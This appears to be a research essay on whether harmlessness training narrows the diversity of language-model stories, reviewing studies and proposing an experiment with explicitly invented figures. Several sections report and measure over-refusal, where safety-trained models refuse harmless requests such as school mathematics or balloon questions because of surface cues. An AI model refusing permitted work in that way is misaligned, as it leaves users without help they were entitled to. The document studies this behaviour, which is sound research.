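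This evidence is weaker than it looks, because none of the models had preference tuning without safety data. The instruction preferences might have raised diversity while the safety preferences lowered it by about as much. Comparing the figures with Kirk and colleagues' doesn't settle this, since Janiak and colleagues changed the logical measure and trained on different data. The baseline model had also already been through SFT, so any diversity lost during SFT doesn't appear. The harmless prompts were instructions and Reddit posts to summarize, and stories weren't tested separately.

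### Refusals as a nearly fixed target

Harmlessness training can make replies to harmful prompts repetitive because, in most training data, thousands of different harmful requests have nearly the same correct answer. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, compared two aligned models' answers to 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful instructions from the same dataset. The most common five-word opening appeared in about 1 per cent of answers to the safe instructions and over 20 per cent of answers to the harmful ones. Half of Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers to the harmful instructions began "I cannot provide information".

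They then tested whether a model learns to refuse the same way it learns any fixed sentence. They trained one model to answer harmful prompts with a standard refusal, another with a fluent but unrelated sentence, and a third with a safe reply written for each prompt. The first two reproduced their sentences almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, including on harmful prompts they hadn't seen. The third never settled on a single reply.

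Zhang and colleagues also measured the size of the gradient, or how strongly each kind of answer would change the weights of the model's output layer, before any training. It was 58.6 for the standard refusal, 54.4 for the unrelated sentence, and 7.3 for the replies written for each prompt. The natural replies were already plausible outputs for the model, whereas a short fixed sentence required a large change. The experiment didn't test whether such a large change would also disturb the model's other writing, and the measurement doesn't separate the effect of fixed wording from that of short length.

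The study is mainly about why models lose their safety training so easily when fine-tuned again. Safety training held up better with replies written for each prompt than with fixed refusals. The lack of diversity is in the target answers, which don't need to be identical to avoid harm. This fits the earlier result that a different source of training pairs removed most of the repetition.

Each model in this experiment trained on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones. With that proportion, the choice of safe reply made little difference to how closely the models' ordinary answers matched reference answers. This suggests the effects on ordinary answers were small, but matching a reference measures quality, and a model could match equally well with much less variety in its answers.

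### Refusing harmless requests

A fixed refusal can spread to harmless requests if the model learns the wrong cue for it. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, give the example of a request for help creating a fake testimonial video with paid actors. The request is harmful because it is deceptive, but it also contains the harmless phrases "Can you help me" and "create a video". Training that pairs the whole request with a refusal can teach the model to associate those phrases with refusal too.

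To test this, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from the training prompts and keep everything else. For example, a request for ways to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one for ways to open it legally and securely. A version of Llama 3 with its safety behaviour largely removed refused 3.6 per cent of these cleaned prompts. After training only on harmful prompts and refusals, it refused all the cleaned prompts. It still refused 71 per cent when ordinary instructions carried 80 per cent of the weight in training. Rewording the cleaned prompts to share few details with the originals lowered this to 45 per cent, which is consistent with particular cues triggering the refusals.

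The effect extended to requests unrelated to harm. The table shows the share of harmless prompts the model refused when the harmless part of its training data was about 22,000 general instructions, and when it was 248 harmless examples built from the cleaned prompts.

| Harmless prompts | Before safety training | With general instructions | With cleaned prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
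| Database queries | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| General user requests (Koala) | 5% | 57.2% | 21.1% |

The improvement from so few examples supports the explanation, because the cleaned prompts are the examples that teach a model which parts of a request don't call for refusal. These examples also modestly increased the share of harmful prompts that the model did not refuse. The middle column shows how badly this kind of training can go wrong rather than what normally happens, since no widely used assistant refuses nearly all school mathematics. A keyword search identified the refusals and may have misclassified some replies.

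The form of the refusal also matters. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful ones, varying only the answers to the harmful ones. They counted how often the models answered harmless prompts that sound dangerous, like a question about how to blow up a balloon.

| Answers to harmful prompts in training | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
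|---|---|---|
| Standard refusal, then a reason | 39% | 49% |
| Standard refusal only | 48% | 56% |
| Reason only | 71% | 75% |
| Reason only, naming what was requested | 80% | 83% |

All of these models complied with at most 8 per cent of the harmful prompts in the two main safety tests, so the gains came with little loss of safety. The wording of the refusal was only part of the problem. When Kim and Kim replaced it with "Thank you for asking!", followed by the reason, Llama answered only 44 per cent of the harmless prompts. Any fixed opening that appears only with harmful requests seems to make the model rely on simple cues. Using fifteen different refusal wordings worked better than using one, with 55 per cent of the harmless prompts answered, but not as well as using none.

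Kim and Kim then added the refusal only to training examples that contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72 per cent of harmless "shoot" prompts, down from 88. For "money" the share fell from 60 to 36 per cent, and for "steal" from 64 to 52. Each test had only 50 prompts, so the smaller differences could be chance, but the share fell for all five words they tried. Several of those words are very common in requests for fiction. If a developer's refusal data also include harmful requests disguised as fiction, "write a story" could itself become a cue to refuse, though neither study tested this.

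It isn't settled how much fixed refusals contribute to the problem. Zhang, Abdullah and their co-authors found that models trained on fixed refusals and models trained on replies written for each prompt refused harmless but sensitive requests about equally often. Their study used different safety data and a different way of writing the replies, either of which might explain the disagreement. The strength of training matters too. Janiak and colleagues kept their PPO model close to its starting point because false refusals rose steeply when it drifted further. With that limit, the model refused about 5 per cent or less of the harmless prompts in each set.

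### Sensitive prompts and ordinary stories

There is fairly good evidence that harmlessness training narrows the answers to sensitive prompts, but whether it narrows ordinary stories is a separate question. Models trained on standard refusals give very similar answers to very different harmful requests, and can respond the same way to harmless requests that resemble them. This affects story prompts about poisoners or bank robbers far more than prompts about lighthouses.

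Occasional refusals can misleadingly inflate the usual diversity scores, just as junk output from a base model does. Suppose a model answers a prompt about a poisoner ten times, and the score is the average distance between pairs of responses. Any two stories are 0.3 apart, the refusals are identical, and each refusal is 0.9 from each story. Ten stories would score 0.30 and ten refusals would score 0, but five of each would score 0.57.

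Refusals can't explain much of the measured diversity loss on ordinary story prompts. The average fell from 6.9 effective stories for the base model to 2.6 for the finished Olmo 3 models, and a set of identical refusals counts as one effective story. If the finished models had kept the base model's full range on every prompt they answered, they would have had to refuse about 73 per cent of the prompts outright to lower the average that far. They evidently answered almost all of them, since their stories nearly always beat the base model's.

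Harmlessness training could still affect ordinary stories by making the model favor milder plots without ever refusing, as complaints about tame villains and moral lessons suggest. Preference tuning could cause this, since even a slightly higher reward for gentle stories could shift what the model usually writes. Kim and Kim found that standard refusals lowered the entropy of the first word in answers to harmful prompts and to harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, but they describe no similar drop on ordinary instructions, which they also tested. This gives only a faint hint about how far such effects reach, because a model's first words can vary even if its plots all lead to the same reconciliation.

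## How an experiment could separate the two causes

A research team could separate the two causes by training several copies of one model that differ only in their preference data. The team could use a factorial design, in which each copy gets harmlessness training, helpfulness tuning, both, or neither. This would let the team measure the effect of harmlessness training with and without helpfulness tuning.

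Two recent studies each implemented part of this design. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) used DPO to train four open models on safety alone, on helpfulness alone, on both at once, and on one after the other in either order. But these models were agents using simulated software tools, and Plaut scored them on safety and helpfulness, not diversity. All four models had also already had safety training from their developers, so no version was without it.

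Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, had a cleaner starting point. They ran SFT on the base versions of eight open models, using about 52,000 ordinary instructions, then trained the models on safety preferences alone. After SFT, the models still gave unsafe answers to 29 to 54 per cent of the prompts in one safety test. Cherednichenko and Klypa also counted distinct answers to open-ended requests after the safety training, but they gave no counts for the SFT checkpoints, so the effect of the safety training on diversity remains unknown.

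### Five versions of one checkpoint

The experiment would start with SFT on data without safety examples or refusals. The team would then make the five versions below from that one checkpoint. The last column gives invented values for the mean embedding distance between stories written for the same ordinary prompt.

| Version | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | Layout pairs | Diversity (invented) |
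|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (the SFT checkpoint) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Placebo | 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 0.47 |
| Helpfulness only | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0.30 |
| Harmlessness only | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.44 |
| Both | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0.27 |

The layout pairs serve as a placebo in this experiment. Each pair contains the same answer twice, once as a single block of text and once in short paragraphs, and the version in paragraphs always gets the higher reward. In theory, training on these pairs should not change a model's plots, because the rewards depend only on layout. If a model trained on them still wrote less varied stories, the loss of variety would have to be a side effect of the training procedure.

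The layout pairs also keep the amount of training equal. Without them, the version with both objectives would be trained on twice as many pairs as the versions with one. They may also help the harmlessness version. When Yang and colleagues trained a model only on judgements about harm, it came close to giving every user the same apology. Layout pairs built from ordinary answers would help keep the model answering ordinary requests, without rewarding it for answering them well.

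This placebo doesn't control for any preference raters have for familiar text, because that bias would be present in the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs but not in the layout pairs. The team would have to check for it separately by measuring how often a base model assigns the higher probability to the preferred answer in each dataset. A model can also learn a layout rule by changing very few tokens, so training on the placebo may alter the model less than training on content preferences does.

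### Dividing up the loss

In the invented results, diversity falls from 0.50 with neither objective to 0.27 with both, a loss of 0.23. How much of this loss is due to harmlessness training depends on which models are compared. Adding it to the SFT checkpoint lowers the score from 0.50 to 0.44, but adding it to helpfulness tuning lowers it only from 0.30 to 0.27.

| | Loss if added first | Loss if added last | Average | Share of total loss |
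|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.185 | 80% |
| Harmlessness | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.045 | 20% |
| Sum | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 100% |

"First" and "last" describe the order in which the team compares the versions, not the order of training. The averages add up to the correct total of 0.23, while the two losses in the first column add up to more and those in the second column to less. Game theorists call this kind of average a Shapley value and use it to divide a joint result among the parties that produced it.

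The 20 per cent is therefore a reasonable convention, but the experiment would be equally consistent with a share of 13 per cent (0.03 of 0.23) or 26 per cent (0.06 of 0.23). The share due to harmlessness has no single value because the effect of harmlessness training depends on whether the model also has helpfulness tuning (a statistical interaction). For a developer who needs a helpful assistant, the most useful figure is 0.03, the diversity the assistant would regain without its harmlessness data.

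An interaction like this could arise if both kinds of preference count against the same stories. For example, if helpfulness raters and harmlessness raters both dislike bleak endings, training on whichever objective comes first would remove most of those endings and leave few for the other to remove.

The placebo allows another explanation of the interaction. In the invented results, the placebo alone lowers the score by 0.03, to 0.47, and every trained version would lose that amount once. Measured from 0.47, harmlessness pairs lower the score by 0.03 whether or not the model is also trained on helpfulness pairs, so the interaction disappears. The total loss is then 0.03 from preference tuning itself, 0.03 from harmlessness and 0.17 from helpfulness. If the placebo had left the score at 0.50, overlapping preferences would be the better explanation.

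The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. On a proportional scale there is hardly any interaction, because harmlessness training removes 12 per cent of the remaining diversity when added first and 10 per cent when added last. The team should therefore choose its measure and scale before seeing the results.

### Keeping the amount of change comparable

Versions trained on equal numbers of pairs may still move different distances from the SFT checkpoint. The DPO setting β is meant to limit this movement, but Cherednichenko and Klypa tried several values on Llama 3.1 and found that β did not control it predictably. The team would therefore have to measure each version's KL divergence from the checkpoint directly, using answers sampled from that version. A divergence of 3 means that the trained version typically gives its own answers about 20 times the probability that the checkpoint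 gives them.

Versions trained on the same number of pairs will rarely have the same KL divergence, but the team can save copies of each version throughout training. They can then compare copies after equal numbers of pairs to see what a given amount of data does, and at equal KL divergence to see whether harmlessness preferences narrow a model more than other preferences do for the same amount of change.

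The team should match KL on the training prompts, not the story prompts. Harmlessness training might greatly change a model's answers to dangerous requests but barely change its stories. That would be an important finding about spillover, and matching on the story prompts would hide it by forcing every version to change equally on stories.

The choice of training algorithm could matter as much as the data. Before safety training, Cherednichenko and Klypa's models refused about 2 per cent of harmless requests that sound dangerous. DPO raised this to between 11 and 45 per cent, depending on the model. Their own algorithm raised it only to between 3 and 5 per cent on the same data, though it was somewhat less effective against harmful requests in most tests. A result for harmlessness training with DPO might not hold for other algorithms, so the team should repeat the experiment with at least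 one of them.

Each version also needs several training runs with different random seeds. Plaut used three, which might be too few here. Suppose repeated runs of one version have a standard deviation of 0.015. With three runs of each version, a difference of 0.03 between two versions would have a standard error of 0.012 and would not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. With five runs of each, the standard error would be 0.009 and the difference would reach it. The interaction combines the scores of four versions, so measuring it as precisely would take even more runs.

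### Story prompts and blind ratings

The stories should come from three sets of prompts. Neutral prompts, such as one about a lighthouse keeper or a family moving house, involve nothing harmful, so any diversity lost to harmlessness training there is spillover. Dark but legitimate prompts involve crime, cruelty or despair of a kind found in ordinary published fiction, such as a story about a poisoner whom nobody suspects. Sensitive prompts come close to the limit of what an assistant should write, such as a persuasive speech by a character who recruits for a violent movement. Refusing some of these may be right, so lower diversity there isn't necessarily a fault.

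If each set had 100 prompts and each version wrote 16 stories per prompt, the number Karouzos and colleagues used, the five versions would write 24,000 stories per seed. All five come from the same checkpoint, so they would receive the prompts in the same chat template. This would avoid the change of format that complicates comparisons with base models.

The team could also test a guess by Hamilton and Mimno, who wondered whether alignment steers models toward the safest stories in their training data. The team would prompt each version to "write a story" many times and count how often Elias, lighthouses and the other recurring words appear. If these words became common after helpfulness tuning but not after harmlessness training, the guess would look doubtful.

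People would also have to rate the stories, without knowing which version wrote each one. One group of readers should rate originality and another should rate quality, because someone who enjoys a story may also call it original. Readers judge originality partly by comparison with what else they have just read, as West and Potts's poetry contests illustrated, so each batch should contain the same number of stories from every version.

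If the team also used language models as judges, it could copy two of Plaut's precautions. Plaut used two judging models and scored each trained model with the one that had not supplied its training preferences, so that a model couldn't score well by learning one judge's quirks. Plaut also removed every mention of safety from the standard instructions for judging helpfulness in these tasks, because they had largely measured whether the agent finished the task *safely*. After that change, helpfulness and safety scores were almost uncorrelated in the training data (*R*² = 0.01). Instructions for judging a story's quality would need the same care, since a judge asked whether a story is "appropriate" would partly be rating its harmlessness.

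### How to count refusals

The harmlessness version will probably refuse some prompts, especially dark ones. These refusals can't just be included in the usual diversity score, because a few of them can raise it. The team could instead treat each refusal as a missing story and count how many different stories a user gets from 16 requests, which would capture the variety lost to both refusals and repetition. Or it could drop the refusals and measure diversity among the remaining stories, which would show whether the model has become narrower when it does write.

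Dropping refusals creates a selection bias, because models don't refuse at random. Suppose the SFT checkpoint has a diversity score of 0.60 on 50 prompts about crime and 0.40 on 50 about family life, an average of 0.50. After further training, the model refuses every crime prompt and writes as before on the others. Its average over the prompts it answers is 0.40, so it seems less diverse even though its family stories are as varied as they were. If the family stories had been the more varied ones, the same refusals would have made the model seem more diverse.

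Comparing versions only on prompts that all of them answer would fix this, but it would leave out the prompts that harmlessness training affects most. The same bias can occur within a single prompt. A model asked for a story about two brothers might write about a murder half the time and a reconciliation the other half. If training then makes it refuse whenever it would have written about the murder, only the reconciliations remain. The user does lose variety, but the lower score comes from the refusals and not from any change in the remaining stories.

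The team should separately report the refusal rate for each prompt set, the number of different stories per 16 requests, and the diversity of stories on the prompts that every version answered. To measure that diversity, it should keep sampling until each version has written 16 stories for each of those prompts, because some diversity scores depend on how many stories are compared.

Some answers fall between a refusal and a normal story. A model may write the story but add a warning, or replace the poisoner with an innocent herbalist without saying so. Raters would have to label these cases separately. The team should remove the warnings before computing diversity, since a repeated warning makes different stories look alike. Janiak and colleagues use a false rejection rate, which counts refusals of harmless prompts. It suits the neutral and dark sets but not the sensitive set, where people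 will disagree about what the model should have refused.

### Data with separate labels

Two public datasets label helpfulness and harmlessness separately for the same answers. For the older one, *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), annotators ranked the answers to each question twice, once for each quality. The helpfulness ranking ignored harm, so clear instructions for making methamphetamine would rank high on helpfulness and very low on harmlessness. The larger of the dataset's two releases has 361,903 comparisons for each quality.

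Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) also labelled helpfulness and harmlessness separately in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, and collected a combined judgement in which annotators weighed one against the other. The full dataset has 166,800 preference comparisons, counting both the separate and the combined judgements. Researchers still use it; for example, *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) takes 10,000 samples from it and scores the two qualities with separate reward models.

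PKU-SafeRLHF labels the same answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, so two models could train on the same prompts and answers, and only the preferred answer would differ. The helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected come from different conversations, so two models trained on them might differ because of the prompts rather than the preferences.

The version with both objectives needs more thought, because the two labels sometimes conflict. If *z* is the amount by which training has shifted the log-odds in favour of one answer, scaled by β, then DPO on both labels minimizes

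$$-\log\sigma(z) - \log\sigma(-z)$$

for that pair. The minimum is at *z* = 0, where the odds are the same as before training. The model would therefore learn only from pairs on which the labels agree, unless the team used the combined judgements instead.

The labels are also noisy. In BeaverTails, annotators agreed 62.4 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 60.9 per cent on harmlessness. *Safe RLHF* (2023), from the same project, reports 69.0 per cent for helpfulness and 66.5 per cent for safety, compared with 61.7 per cent when annotators gave one overall preference. Helpfulness and harmlessness labels are about equally noisy in both cases, so noise shouldn't bias the comparison much. But the overall preference labels may give a weaker training signal, which is another reason to measure KL.

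The prompts are a more serious weakness. The BeaverTails questions come from attempts to provoke models into harmful answers, and language models generated most of the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts to fit 19 categories of harm. The answers rated helpful in these datasets would therefore often help someone commit a crime. Answers in the smaller BeaverTails release are also short, averaging 61 words. A model trained on this helpfulness data might learn to comply with dangerous requests without learning much about what users like in ordinary answers, let alone in stories.

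Few alternatives exist. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of Anthropic's dataset, found only two closely related open datasets, one of them BeaverTails. A workable compromise would be to run the main experiment with Bai and colleagues' helpfulness comparisons and PKU-SafeRLHF's harmlessness labels, then repeat it with PKU-SafeRLHF's labels for both. If harmlessness training had a similar effect both times, the difference in prompts would probably not explain it.

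### Reward models with one objective

The team could first run a test that takes less compute than training a writer. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained reward models on Bai and colleagues' data for helpfulness only, harmlessness only, and both. They used six small models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, with three seeds each, for a total of 54 reward models.

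The team could use reward models like these to score several thousand stories from the SFT checkpoint on each objective, then use the formula for the optimum to predict how common each plot should become. If the harmlessness model gave nearly the same score to every lighthouse story, training on its reward would do little to make any of them rarer. If it scored reconciliations slightly above feuds, even that small difference could make feuds noticeably rarer at a low β. Tanwar and Atanasova's own reward models are probably too small for this, and their scores for fiction might be unreliable because the models were trained on conversations.

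Their results are also a reason not to train a writer on harmlessness alone. In a test that included harmless questions that sound dangerous, the harmlessness-only models ranked a proper answer above a refusal just 5.8 per cent of the time. On one set of ordinary requests, they picked the better answer 17.8 per cent of the time, compared with 87.4 per cent for the helpfulness-only models. A writer trained only on such a reward would probably refuse almost everything, so its stories would reveal little about the milder harmlessness training in real assistants.

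The reward models trained on both objectives gave scores closer to zero, even when they chose correctly. At the same β, a language model trained on these scores would move less from its starting point and might keep more diversity for that reason alone. This effect of weaker rewards would look like an interaction between helpfulness and harmlessness. Comparing models at equal KL would guard against this mistake.

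### Retraining Olmo 3 without its safety data

The Olmo 3 models lost much of their diversity during SFT, before any preference tuning. With the released training data, a team could repeat that stage and replace the safety prompts with the same number of ordinary examples, so that the original and retrained models train on equal amounts of data. The Instruct model's SFT started from a Think checkpoint, so the team would have to go back to the base model and check Think's data for safety examples too.

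Removing the labelled safety sets would still leave some harmlessness training in the data. Other companies' assistants wrote many of the remaining answers, and some of those answers may be refusals or reflect the assistants' caution. The team could filter out obvious refusals, but a habit of writing gentle stories would be much harder to detect. The comparison would therefore measure the effect of Olmo 3's safety data, and might underestimate the effect of harmlessness training in general.

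The team could also include or leave out the safety pairs at the DPO stage. Combining the choices at the two stages gives four models, with safety data in both stages, in SFT only, in DPO only, or in neither. Comparing them would show whether safety data affect stories more as examples to imitate or as preferences. This design would also be closer to a real developer's recipe than the experiment with equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, since safety data make up only a small part of the mixture.

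Removing safety behaviour from a finished model would be a weaker test, because the removal may change other things about how the model writes.

### Results that would favour each view

If preference tuning in general narrows a model's range, training on helpfulness pairs and training on harmlessness pairs should reduce diversity by similar amounts at equal KL, including on neutral prompts. A base model should also tend to assign higher probability to the preferred answers in both datasets. If diversity falls in the placebo version too, that would support a stronger form of this view, in which the training procedure narrows stories even when the preferences are unrelated to their content. If helpfulness pairs reduce diversity a lot and harmlessness pairs reduce it very little, that would suggest that what the raters reward matters more than the training method.

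If harmlessness training itself reduces creativity, adding harmlessness pairs to helpfulness tuning should make stories less varied, and by more than adding layout pairs does. The most convincing evidence would be a loss of variety on neutral prompts among stories of the same mood, since a shift towards happier plots couldn't explain it. Readers should also find the stories less original. If the loss appeared only on dark prompts, it would be real but limited to the subjects the training covers. If it disappeared once the team allowed for refusals, the problem would be how often the model refuses, not what it writes.

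The ratings matter most for the view that little creativity is lost. This view predicts that embedding distances fall while readers rate the stories as no less original, or that the versions hardly differ once the team compares only coherent stories. The SFT checkpoint already follows instructions and should produce much less junk than a base model, so this experiment would be a fairly hard test of the view. If the preference-tuned versions still wrote noticeably fewer kinds of good story than the checkpoint, removing junk could not be the main explanation for the drop in diversity.
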